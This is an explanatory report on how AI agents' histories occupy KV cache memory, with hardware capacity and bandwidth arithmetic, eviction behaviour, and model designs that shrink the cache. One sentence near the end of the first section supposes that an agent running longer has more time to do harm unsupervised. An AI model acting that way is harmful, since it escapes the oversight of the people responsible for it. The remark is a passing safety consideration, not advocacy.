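# Memory hardware limits and long-running autonomous AI agents

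## What does an AI agent remember, and where is it stored?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and choosing its next step after each result. Companies sell agents that write software, do research and operate computers, and some of them run for hours unsupervised. A long task builds up a history of instructions, commands and results, which the model must take into account at every step. While the model works, a processed form of this history is kept in a small, very fast memory beside the chip that runs the model. That memory is expensive, and many users share it. The amount agents need may therefore affect how long they can work alone, and perhaps how safely.

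### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, using the example of a programmer who asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model only turns text into more text. A program around it, called the scaffold or harness, does everything else. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, rules about which folders the agent may change, the current folder, and finally the programmer's request.

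The model's first reply is a tool call, in this case a command to print the README file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the call and the file's text to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The next reply might be an edit to the file. This repeats until the model's reply contains no tool call, only a message that the diagram is done. If the programmer then asks for a bike shed to be added to the diagram, the scaffold adds that request to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again.

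This cycle is the agent loop. The model does not change between calls, so the agent's apparent memory of the task is the text that the scaffold sends back. The scaffold can also leave things out. In the agents studied in *Lachesis* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold drops the model's reasoning when the user sends a new message. When a helper agent returns its result, the scaffold discards the rest of that helper's history.

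Models handle text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and Bolin notes that the model's own output counts towards it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports a million-token window for that model, which was released in September 2026. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*.

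*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in their daily work. In the median step, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of old history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. *TraceDance* (2026) gives a lower figure, an average of 62,000 tokens at the end of a Claude Code session. Part of the gap probably arises because a very long session adds thousands of steps to *TraceLab*'s per-step median but only one entry to *TraceDance*'s per-session average. Yang and colleagues put an agent's peak context at 29 times that of a conventional chatbot.

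### Why the history takes up memory

Inside the model, tokens influence one another through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model scores that token and every earlier one by comparing the new token's query with their keys. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values, so the tokens with the highest scores contribute most. This lets the model interpret a file name in the latest command using the line 50,000 tokens earlier where the file was first mentioned. The model repeats this process in successive layers.

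The number of comparisons grows with the square of the history's length, so a history ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. Most of them need doing only once, because an earlier token's key and value do not depend on later tokens. The model can compute each key and value once and keep them in the KV cache. The cache contains arrays of numbers, which OpenAI's guide to prompt caching distinguishes from the tokens themselves.

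Caching greatly reduces the number of tokens a model has to process. In *DualPath*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded coding tasks that took an average of 157 rounds, with 429 new tokens per round and an average context of 32,700 tokens. At these averages, a run adds about 67,000 tokens. Without a cache, the model would have to process about five million, because it would reprocess the whole context in every round.

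A server can take the unchanged earlier part of a history from a stored KV cache, which engineers call prefix reuse. If anything early in the history changes, every key and value after the change is out of date, so the Codex scaffold tries only to add to the end of the prompt. For example, when the programmer moves to a different folder partway through, the scaffold appends a note about the move and leaves the original line alone. Bolin lists changes that prevent this reuse, such as switching models or altering the list of tools mid-conversation.

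Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, says the KV cache speeds up the model but adds to its memory use, since every key and value must be stored. The cache grows with each token of history and each additional user, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same size.

While a model is actively writing, what it remembers is stored alongside its weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor. In the Nvidia server that Yang and colleagues simulated, each processor reads its HBM at 8 terabytes per second. Its link to the server's ordinary memory carries 63 gigabytes per second, less than a hundredth as much.

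That difference matters because of the way models produce text. A call to a model has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the input, many tokens in parallel, and fills the KV cache, and the chip's speed at arithmetic sets the pace. During decode, it writes the output one token at a time. For each of those tokens, as *SPLASH* (2026) explains, the chip has to read the weights and the entire KV cache again, so the speed of the memory sets the pace. (Some newer designs read only part of the cache.)

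*VeriCache* (2026) gives figures for a small model with 16 gigabytes of weights, running on a chip that reads 3 terabytes per second. At 5,000 tokens of context, the KV cache takes up 0.6 gigabytes and each new token takes about 5 milliseconds. At 500,000 tokens, the cache takes up 60 gigabytes and each new token takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time the chip needs to read all 76 gigabytes of weights and cache. A long history therefore slows down every token the agent generates, even when the cache fits in memory.

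### Four places where information can live

Sources use the word "memory" differently, which causes some confusion. NVIDIA, which sells storage hardware for KV caches, calls the cache an agent's long-term memory. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window to working memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) groups the KV cache with the weights as "internal" memory and contrasts both with "external" records such as text and databases. It is easier to compare the places where an agent's information is stored by how fast they are, how long their contents last and whether a person can read them.

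| Place | Speed | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, in HBM | Nanoseconds | Until the developer replaces the model | No |
| KV cache in HBM | Nanoseconds | While the agent is active, then usually minutes | No |
| KV cache in cheaper memory or storage | 10–100 nanoseconds (ordinary memory), microseconds (local solid-state drive), milliseconds (shared storage) | Minutes to hours | No |
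| Text in files and databases | A tool call, then prefill | Until someone deletes it | Yes, unless encrypted |

A model's weights store what it learned in training, such as Python syntax. An agent's work does not change the weights unless the developer later trains the model on a record of that work.

The hardware access times come from NVIDIA, and they understate the gap between HBM and ordinary memory. A 100-nanosecond wait is negligible for an agent, but before the server can use a cache it has moved out of HBM, it has to transfer tens of gigabytes back over the slow link, which takes much longer. Moving caches out of HBM still makes sense because agents spend much of their time waiting. Human thinking time made up 92% of total session time in Zhu and colleagues' data. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that commercial sessions sat idle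 for minutes to hours between steps.

Providers keep a cache for only a limited time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts with each use, or an hour for a higher fee. For its newer models, OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price, but it guarantees only the discount for reused tokens, not that the stored numbers are still there. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, which end in June 2026, the cache was gone for some calls made after five idle minutes and for nearly all calls made after an hour.

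If a server loses a KV cache, it can rebuild it by running prefill on the same text, as long as the text survives. This takes time and money, but no information is lost. Nothing else in the system can restore the text in readable form if it is lost. Claude Code and Codex both save a log of each session by default, and an agent can also write notes to a file and read them later.

Supervisors also rely on these records. A person can find out what an agent did last night by reading the commands in its log, but not by looking at the KV cache, which is billions of numbers. Parts of the log may be unreadable, however. Zhu and colleagues found tool calls and their results in plain text, but the model's reasoning was encrypted. Codex also encrypts part of the history during compaction, when it replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter version. Bolin reports that the new version includes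 an encrypted item that OpenAI's servers can use but the user cannot read.

### Three limits that people confuse

When someone says that an agent has run out of memory, they may mean any of three things.

A model's developer sets its context window, largely through the lengths of text used in training, and customers cannot extend it by buying hardware. When an agent's history reaches the limit, the scaffold has to shorten it or stop. In data from Zhu and colleagues, the longest 1% of Claude histories exceed 918,000 tokens, while the Codex histories level off near 231,000 because the models behind Codex had a shorter window.

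Free memory depends on the machine and how busy it is. The model's weights take up part of the HBM, and the KV caches of all running requests must fit in the rest. *FlashOffloading* (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose design already compresses the cache, needs 97.5 gigabytes for a single history of a million tokens. Typical chips have 64 to 128 gigabytes in total. Shorter histories can also fill the memory if there are enough of them. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) finds that an 80-gigabyte chip is full at about 14 simultaneous sessions of 32,000 tokens each.

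The remaining limit is how well the model uses what is in its window. As the number of tokens grows, the model becomes less accurate at recalling any particular one, a problem engineers call "context rot". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says the decline is gradual and appears in all models, though it is gentler in some. The essay offers two possible reasons. The number of pairs of tokens that could matter to each other grows faster than the history does, and training data contain more short texts than long ones, so models get less practice with connections between distant tokens. Both are plausible, but the essay reports no experiment that distinguishes their effects.

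More HBM directly relieves only the shortage of free memory. An agent with a whole rack of chips to itself would still reach the end of its context window and miss things inside it. Cheaper memory could help with these other limits indirectly if developers used it to train models on longer texts, which also takes memory.

It is unclear whether scarce memory limits how long agents can work, since they might get by on summaries and notes, or fail for other reasons well before memory becomes the problem. It is also unclear whether easing the shortage would change how dangerous agents are. An agent that can keep going for longer has more time to do harm unsupervised, but one that keeps its full history is less likely to lose an instruction it received at the start.

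## How much memory does a long agent run need, and what happens when it runs short?

A model's published design is enough to work out how much memory an agent's history takes up. With standard attention, every token adds the same number of bytes to the KV cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Every layer keeps its own keys and values. Each layer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Some heads share their keys and values to save memory, so the formula uses only the number of separate sets, called KV heads. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

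Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful example because its design is public. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 126 layers and 8 KV heads. Dividing its width of 16,384 numbers by its 128 heads gives a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, the formula gives 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.52 megabytes per token. A history of a million tokens would need about 516 gigabytes. That is more than the combined memory of six Nvidia H100 chips, as Singh (2026) notes in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*.

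Llama is useful here only for the arithmetic. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) puts Llama's context window at 128,000 tokens, and many newer models need much less memory per token. But a token's content doesn't affect how much memory it takes up, so one from an irrelevant error log uses as much as one from the user's instructions.

### How many sessions fit on one machine

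Providers serve many agents from the same machine. If each session has its own history, the number that fit is

N = (M − W) / (k × L)

where M is the machine's total HBM, W is the size of the weights, k is the number of bytes per token and L is the number of tokens in each session.

A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, 192 per chip. Llama's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, which leaves 726 for session histories. A history of 119,000 tokens, the median that Zhu and colleagues recorded, needs 61 gigabytes, so 11 sessions fit. If each history were a million tokens long, only one session would fit.

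This is an upper limit, because a server also needs some working space, but it is fairly accurate in practice. In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller model on an H100 that had about 32 gigabytes free for caches. A 50,000-token history took up 4.6 gigabytes, so they calculated that about six such histories would fit. They then started up to 20 agents at once, but the chip worked on only four to nine requests at a time, however many they started.

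N is the number of histories, not tasks. An agent that delegates work to helper agents holds several histories at once, as Yang and colleagues point out, so one user's task can account for several of the N histories.

### What recorded sessions need

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published in August 2026. The firm's staff logged each request in their own sessions with coding agents, and the benchmark replays 393 of these sessions, all from Claude Code, on different servers. It replaces the text with filler but keeps each request's length, timing and overlap with earlier requests. The load on a server's memory should therefore be close to that of the original sessions.

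In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, the median input was 88,000 tokens long. One in ten exceeded 272,000 tokens, and one in a hundred exceeded 675,000. The formula uses a single value for L, which hides this spread. A history at the 99th percentile needs nearly eight times as much memory as the median one, so a few long sessions at once can fill a server that normally has memory to spare. Helper agents make memory use more uneven. About 44% of the sessions used at least one, and the helpers typically ran for a couple of minutes.

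SemiAnalysis says most of its team are power users of AI, so other customers' sessions may be shorter. Still, the median is in the same range as the one Zhu and colleagues found for a different group of developers.

Quilici and colleagues also compared two generations of Nvidia server running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200.

| | B200 server | B300 server |
| --- | --- | --- |
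| Sessions running at once | 196 | 384 |
| Cached tokens that fit in HBM | about 22 million | about 43 million |
| Room per session | about 112,000 tokens | about 112,000 tokens |
| Lookups served from HBM | 73% | 91% |
| Lookups served from ordinary memory | nearly 20% | 1.4% |

The server with 50% more memory had almost twice the room because the weights take up the same amount of space on both servers. If they fill half of the smaller server, increasing total memory from 1 unit to 1.5 increases what is left from 0.5 to 1. The real numbers are probably close to this. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each, just over half of the B200 server's 1,536 gigabytes.

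The same arithmetic works against older chips. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200, which has less HBM, could compete on cost with a few sessions but not with many. (The comparison also gives a sense of how far designs have moved on from Llama 3.1. At 0.52 megabytes per token, 22 million tokens would need more than 11 terabytes, so DeepSeek V4 Pro must store far less.)

The B300's much higher rate of successful lookups in HBM is harder to explain, because both servers had almost exactly the same room per session. A larger pool might absorb bursts better because a large share of its sessions is less likely to peak at once, but the benchmark did not test this. The chips also differ in other ways, and SemiAnalysis picked one level of load for each. The two servers performed about equally well per dollar, so the extra memory let one machine hold more agents without making each agent much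 cheaper.

### Room for the cache and time to read it

So far this has been about capacity, meaning whether the caches fit. Bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, is a separate limit, and it sets the pace of decode. With standard attention, sessions that are writing at the same time share one reading of the weights, but the chip has to read each session's cache separately. If B is the bandwidth, each new token takes at least

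time per token = (W + N × k × L) / B

The eight-chip server above can read 64 terabytes per second, so a single Llama session with 119,000 tokens would need about 14 milliseconds per token. With 11 such sessions, the time rises to about 23 milliseconds. Each agent then runs at a little under 60% of the speed it would have alone, but the server produces more than six times as much text in total, which is why providers put many sessions on one machine.

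The benefit of sharing shrinks as histories get longer. Singh calculates that with eight sessions on Llama 3.1 405B, reading the caches starts to take longer than reading the weights when each session reaches 196,000 tokens. With 32 sessions, this happens at 49,000 tokens each.

Google charges about 50% more for Gemini tokens when the context is longer than 200,000 tokens. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the chip's arithmetic sets the cost below this length, and the time spent reading the KV cache sets it above. This is an inference from public prices, and Google may have had other reasons.

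A manufacturer can increase memory capacity without increasing bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists 13.4 terabytes of HBM for Nvidia's rack-sized GB200 system and 20.7 terabytes for the GB300, both with a bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. Reading all of that memory once takes about 23 milliseconds on the GB200 and about 36 on the GB300. If an operator filled the GB300 with agents that were all generating text at once, each would run slower than on a full GB200.

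However, agents are rarely all writing at once. An agent waiting for a tool uses no bandwidth, but its cache still takes up memory. In the AgentX recordings, the median wait between requests was about four seconds, and a tenth of the waits lasted more than a minute. Extra capacity therefore helps agents more than you would expect from the bandwidth figures alone.

### When the memory is full

A full server must remove something before accepting more tokens. Many serving programs, including the popular open-source program vLLM, evict whichever cache has gone unused longest. This rule works badly for agents because the server treats an agent waiting for a slow test the same as one whose user has left. Jaiswal and colleagues found that tool calls often lasted longer than an idle cache survived. In the worst case, 76% of requests arrived after the server had moved their cache to slower storage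 or discarded it.

If the server has discarded the cache, it must run prefill on the history again. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) timed this with a small model. For a history of 21,600 tokens, prefill took about 0.15 seconds with the cache in place and about 2 seconds without it, and the gap widened as sessions grew. If the operator kept a copy of the cache in ordinary memory, copying it back is much faster than recomputing it. For a history of 32,000 tokens, SemiAnalysis' *AMD ATOM* reports about 0.32 seconds to copy the cache back and 2.5 seconds to recompute it.

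Some of this overhead comes from evicting the wrong part of a history. Serving programs usually evict from the end, so that sessions with the same opening instructions can keep sharing them. But tokens near the end take the most computation to recompute, because each must attend to everything before it. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) kept the shared opening and began evicting just after it. This cut the time to complete a job by up to 37% without extra memory.

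Recomputation also slows down other agents on the same chip. *Contexture* (Hong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a chip generated 42–48% less text while it was also recomputing evicted history at 8,000 tokens per second.

Customers notice the shortage as higher bills and longer waits. Zhu and colleagues report that cached input costs roughly a tenth as much as new input. Almost all the input in a typical step is old history, so losing the cache makes the input for their median step about nine times as expensive. In their data, most cache misses happened because a person had paused for too long, not because memory was short, but a miss costs the same in either case.

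AMD (2026) ran 128 coding sessions on a system deliberately left short of cache space. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 17.3 seconds to return their first token. After AMD pooled some of the servers' ordinary memory and sped up reloading, that figure fell to 5.4 seconds. AMD was testing its own product, although the baseline also ran on AMD chips.

Hong and colleagues provide the best evidence that memory limits how much work gets done, because they varied only the cache space. They replayed recorded agent sessions on a single H200 chip, increasing the load until the chip could finish no more work per minute.

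| Cache space | Most sessions finished per minute |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 million tokens | 0.59 |
| 1.0 million tokens | 0.45 |
| 0.76 million tokens | 0.35 |

Halving the cache cut the chip's output by about 40%. This suggests that memory was the bottleneck, since a smaller cache should make little difference when arithmetic is the limit. The test covered one model on one chip, so the exact percentage may not apply to large commercial systems.

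A shortage can also outlast its cause. Huang and Liu ran pairs of identical workloads for 90 minutes, except that one of each pair received extra sessions for five minutes near the start. In 9 of 12 pairs, only the server with the burst got stuck. The share of its input that it found in the cache fell from about 95% to about 10%, it completed roughly half as many steps as before, and its backlog was still growing when the test ended. (In two other pairs both servers got stuck, and in one pair neither did.)

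The cause is a feedback loop. When the server slows down, sessions take longer to finish, so more of them are open at once. Their combined histories no longer fit in memory, so the server evicts each session's cache before the session needs it again, and the recomputation slows everything down further. With caching switched off, a similar burst produced a backlog that shrank again afterwards. Refusing new sessions restored only 1 of 7 stuck servers, while suspending some of the sessions already in progress restored all 7 within minutes.

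The main experiment used a small model and artificial sessions. The evidence was weaker with a larger model and more realistic sessions, because some servers got stuck without any burst. Those servers still failed because they had too many histories for the available memory, but this looks more like ordinary overload.

### Why the number of agents falls first

In these experiments the shortage delayed agents, but no agent had to drop any of its history because the server could rebuild a lost cache from the text. At the highest output Hong and colleagues measured, a tenth of sessions took at least six times as long as they would have on an idle chip.

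A single session also uses little of a large server's memory. The B200 server in AgentX had room for about 22 million tokens, and the longest context windows today are around a million, so an agent that filled its entire window would use less than a twentieth of the space. An operator short of memory can raise prices or make new sessions wait, and has little reason to cut off a long run if the customer is willing to pay for it.

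Long runs do cost more, however. If a server costs C dollars per hour and holds N sessions, each session costs C/N per hour, which is proportional to the length of its history. If an agent's history grows steadily, a run that lasts twice as long has an average history twice the size and occupies memory for twice the time, so it uses four times as much memory-time. Once the scaffold starts to shorten the history, each extra hour costs about the same.

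Memory does limit a single run in some cases. The simplest is a machine too small to hold even one run's history. *PACE* (2026) ran coding sessions of a million tokens on a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory, using a model whose full cache would have needed 147 gigabytes. The system therefore had to discard most of the cache. It passed 99% of the checks when it had advance information about which earlier definitions the agent would need, and 33% when it didn't. People who run agents on their own computers are the most likely to face this limit.

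A very large model can cause the same problem on expensive hardware. According to Quilici and colleagues, Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on one B200 server, so an operator has to spread it over several machines before there is room for any history.

Faulty software can halt runs even when each history would fit in memory. Quilici and colleagues describe a program that reserved space for a session's entire history before loading any of it. With 32 sessions of more than 100,000 tokens each, the waiting requests together reserved all the space, so none could proceed. The server locked up after 28 requests. After the developers changed the program to reserve space piece by piece, the same test completed 120 requests.

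Finally, a run can have a deadline or a budget. An agent that must fix a fault before morning may fail because its server is six times slower than usual. A user on a fixed budget may have to stop an agent whose input has become nine times as expensive. More memory would let these runs go on longer, but so would a less busy server or a larger budget.

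## How far can model design and cheaper storage reduce the need for fast memory?

A million tokens of history take up about 516 gigabytes in Llama 3.1 405B, but only about 5 in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out less than two years later. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the model's design, so the developer has to build it in during training and a customer can't add it later. Companies that run the servers can also move idle caches out of HBM into cheaper storage. Both approaches make long runs less expensive, but most of the methods reduce recall, speed or accuracy somewhat, and several do little to extend a single run.

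### Smaller entries

The simplest ways to save memory reduce what the model stores for each token. Llama 3.1 already uses one, grouped-query attention, in which each group of 16 heads shares one set of keys and values. Without sharing, a million tokens would need about 8.3 terabytes, more than the combined HBM of five eight-chip B200 servers. Heads that share a set still use different queries, so they can attend to different tokens, but they can't keep different information about the same token.

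Multi-head latent attention goes further by storing one short list of numbers, the latent, for each token in place of the full keys and values. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) traces the method to DeepSeek-V2, a model from 2024. Each head derives its own keys and values from the list using a matrix learned in training, so all the information the heads use about a token has to fit into that shared list.

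The vLLM team calculated that a design like DeepSeek V3.2's, which uses latent attention in 61 layers, needs about 90 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens at 2 bytes per number. A model with the same number of layers and 8 ordinary KV heads would need about 260 gigabytes.

The remaining option is to use fewer bytes for each number. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 8, which engineers call quantisation, halves the cache. DeepSeek V4 stores most of its cache in 8 bits but keeps 16 for the numbers that encode a token's position. Elmeleegy (2026), in the Nvidia blog post *More Performance From Every Byte*, describes a 4-bit cache format for the company's newer chips. Rounding loses a little detail about every token, and the errors grow as fewer bits are used. As Yang and colleagues point out, it also saves only a constant factor. A 4-bit cache holds four times as many tokens as a 16-bit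 one of the same size, but a history that keeps growing will still fill it.

For an agent on a large server, smaller entries mainly let more runs fit in memory at once, and each run goes faster because the chip has less to read. They make a single run longer only if memory was the limit, for example on a personal computer. They don't change the size of the context window.

### Fewer entries

Latent attention and rounding still store something for every token. DeepSeek V4 merges tokens, so it has far fewer entries to store. The developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two mechanisms that alternate through most of the model's 61 layers. One of them, compressed sparse attention, works like this:

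1. For each token, the model computes an entry and a set of weights.
2. After every 4 tokens, it combines the entries of the latest 8 into one weighted average and stores that. Neighbouring averages overlap, so there is one stored entry for every 4 tokens.
3. When the model processes a new token, a small scoring component called the indexer compares it with every stored entry.
4. Attention uses only the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.

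At a million tokens there are about 250,000 stored entries, so each step uses roughly 0.4% of them.

The other mechanism, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 8,000 entries, few enough for the model to use them all at every step. The 31 layers that use this mechanism take up less than 3% of the cache, and the 30 layers with compressed sparse attention take up the rest.

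Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens unmerged, because recent text tends to matter most and because a token can't use the merged entry for its own group, which would include later tokens. Each stored entry serves as both key and value, which halves the space again.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the resulting cache for a million tokens is 10% the size of V3.2's. The size in gigabytes depends on how precisely each model stores its numbers. The vLLM team calculates that V4's cache would take about 10 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number, but says it takes about half that in practice. If 5 gigabytes is 10% of V3.2's cache, V3.2 needs about 50, which is roughly what it would take at 1 byte per number. DeepSeek therefore seems to have compared both models at low precision, with most of the tenfold saving coming from merging tokens rather than from storing numbers less precisely.

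| Design | Bytes per number | Cache for a million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61 layers with 8 KV heads | 2 | about 260 GB |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | about 90 GB |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | mostly 1 | about 50 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | about 10 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, in practice | mostly 1 | about 5 GB |

Servers get only part of this benefit. A B200 server has roughly 700 gigabytes left after loading V4 Pro's weights, enough for about 135 million tokens at 5 gigabytes per million, but in the AgentX tests it had room for only about 22 million. Working space probably accounts for part of the gap, and the unmerged entries for recent tokens may account for another part. Resuming a session requires these entries, and storing them for the whole history would take about eight times as much space as the merged entries.

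Merging loses exact detail. Suppose an error code appeared in a test log 50,000 tokens ago. In 30 of the layers, the code is stored only in averages over eight tokens, which the model uses only if the indexer picks them. In the other 31, it is part of an average over 128 tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a test in which a long conversation contains eight similar items and the model has to reproduce a particular one. V4 Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at a million. Some of this decline is probably ordinary context rot. Measuring how much comes from merging would require a version of the same model trained without it.

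In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, the indexer also scores groups of tokens by their averages, but the model then uses the original entry for each token in the groups the indexer picks. At a million tokens, this makes the attention calculation 4.9 times as fast during decode. However, the full cache has to stay in memory because the indexer may pick any part of it, so the method reduces reading time and arithmetic but not memory use.

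DeepSeek's approach allows both more runs and longer ones. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needs. DeepSeek also trained it on sequences of up to a million tokens, so it can make use of the long window. V4 uses some of the saved space to keep longer histories. Hugging Face notes that V3.2 dropped its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, while V4 keeps it in conversations that involve tools.

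### Layers with a state of fixed size

Qwen3.5, an earlier model from the same team, uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers. These layers store no entries for individual tokens. Each head has a single table of numbers, the state, which is the same size after a million tokens as after a thousand. For each new token, with query q, key k and value v, the model updates the state S as follows:

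faded state: S′ = α × S

error: e = v − S′ᵀk

new state: S = S′ + β × k eᵀ

output: y = Sᵀq

The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the token itself. It first fades the whole state slightly. Then it looks up the value the state currently gives for the new key and writes in only the difference between that value and the new one. As a rough illustration, if a settings file gives a port number as 8080 and a later command changes it to 9090, the update corrects the old association instead of adding a second one.

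A state of this kind has limited capacity. Values stay fully separate only if their keys are at right angles to each other, and if each key consists of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can meet that condition. With more keys than that, some overlap, and looking up one value also brings back traces of others.

Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a variant of Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet fades a head's whole state at one rate, but the Kimi version gives each row its own rate, so some information can last while the rest fades, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains. In that project's tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to the Kimi version improved mathematics scores by about 2–6 percentage points.

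Both models combine layers that keep a fixed state with layers that use ordinary or latent attention. Qwen3.5 has one layer of ordinary attention for every three with Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 69 layers with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with latent attention, nearly the same ratio. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts Qwen3.5's cache at about 25% of the size it would be if every layer used ordinary attention. It also reports that an even split wastes cache and that a ratio of seven to one reduces recall.

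In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) show what the ordinary layers contribute. They gave small mixed models, including a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a short text, then erased either the KV cache or the fixed state before asking about the text. When asked to look up an item in a small dictionary or list, models with only the KV cache kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy. Models with only the fixed state got nothing right, even with very short lists.

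The fixed state did preserve the gist. After reading "bed", "rest", "pillow" and similar words, models with only the fixed state tended to report wrongly that "sleep" was on the list. An agent might similarly recall a plausible file name that never existed.

Instructions produced the opposite result. When the text told the model to answer only in French, a model with only the KV cache could name the required language when asked, but it answered other questions in English. With only the fixed state, it followed the instruction 70–80% as often as normal. In a long run, an instruction from the start might stay in the KV cache while its effect on the state fades, but the experiment used short texts and small models and did not test this. Erasing half of a model's memory also puts it in a condition that was absent from its training. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers combined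 the KV cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used the facts from the KV cache's text and the language required by the state's text.

Fixed states seem to do little harm to general ability. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model. The version that mixed Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention beat the version that used only ordinary attention on eight of nine tests, and averaged 53.8% against 49.9%. But the tests covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and short programs, and the longest training texts were 32,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about a coding session of half a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Kimi K3's developers support its million-token window with benchmark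 scores but don't report how attention behaves at that length.

A fixed state also makes prefix reuse harder. If a server has a KV cache for 60,000 tokens and a new request shares only the first 50,000, it can reuse those entries and ignore the rest. It can't rewind a fixed state to an earlier token, so it has to save copies at intervals. Quilici and colleagues report that adding this feature to SGLang, another open-source serving program, raised its output on Qwen3.5 from about 47,800 to 53,000 tokens per second per chip.

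A quarter of the layers still store every token, so the cache keeps growing, but more slowly. Operators can fit about four times as many histories into the same space. How long a single run can last also depends on training. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 use nearly the same mix of layers, but Qwen3.5's window is 262,000 tokens and Kimi K3's is a million.

Developers can combine these methods. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 fixed-state layers but replaces the 24 latent-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which the model reads only selected entries.

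### Deleting what the agent no longer needs

Much of an agent's history stops being useful. A page of search results is no longer needed once the agent has opened the right link, while the user's instructions matter until the end. Deleting only the useless parts would save memory with little loss, but the system has to be able to identify them.

Older methods keep the tokens that have received high attention scores so far and delete the rest. *SideQuest* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) explains why this works badly for agents, using the example of an agent that has to find a long weekend after a conference. The agent opens a page with the conference dates, then spends several steps on holiday calendars without needing that page. At the end it needs the page again to cite its sources.

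SideQuest has the model choose which tool results to delete from the cache. Every few steps, the server starts a second line of text generation that runs alongside the main task and shares its cache. A trigger phrase switches the model to managing memory, and it lists the tool results that the agent can do without. The server deletes them when the main task finishes its current step, then discards the second line's text. To train the model for this, Kariyappa and Suh looked back through 215 successful research runs to find when the agent last referred to each result.

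In tests on two sets of research questions with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, SideQuest cut the peak number of tokens in the cache during a task by 56–65%. Accuracy fell by up to 2% on the question set that had supplied the training examples and by 5% on an unfamiliar one. Three attention-based methods, each with a fixed budget of 16,000 or 24,000 tokens, lost far more accuracy at similar savings and often made the model produce text that the scaffold could not interpret. On a single H100, SideQuest raised total output by 84% because more tasks fitted into memory at once.

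The method should also help a single run last longer, since a history less than half the size takes longer to fill the context window. Kariyappa and Suh did not test this directly, and their longest tasks were a little over 120,000 tokens. SideQuest deletes only tool results, so the agent's own reasoning still accumulates. The accuracy loss might be larger in programming, where a file that looked irrelevant can matter hours later. An agent can reopen a file that was deleted from its history, but only if something prompts it to.

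### Moving idle caches to ordinary memory and drives

Offloading moves the whole cache to cheaper storage while the agent waits for a tool or a person. In principle, this preserves all the information but adds delay.

Cheaper storage works because agents reuse almost all of their context. In traces that Wu and colleagues collected, more than 95% of an agent's context carried over from one round to the next, and in coding tasks 98.7% of the input was already cached.

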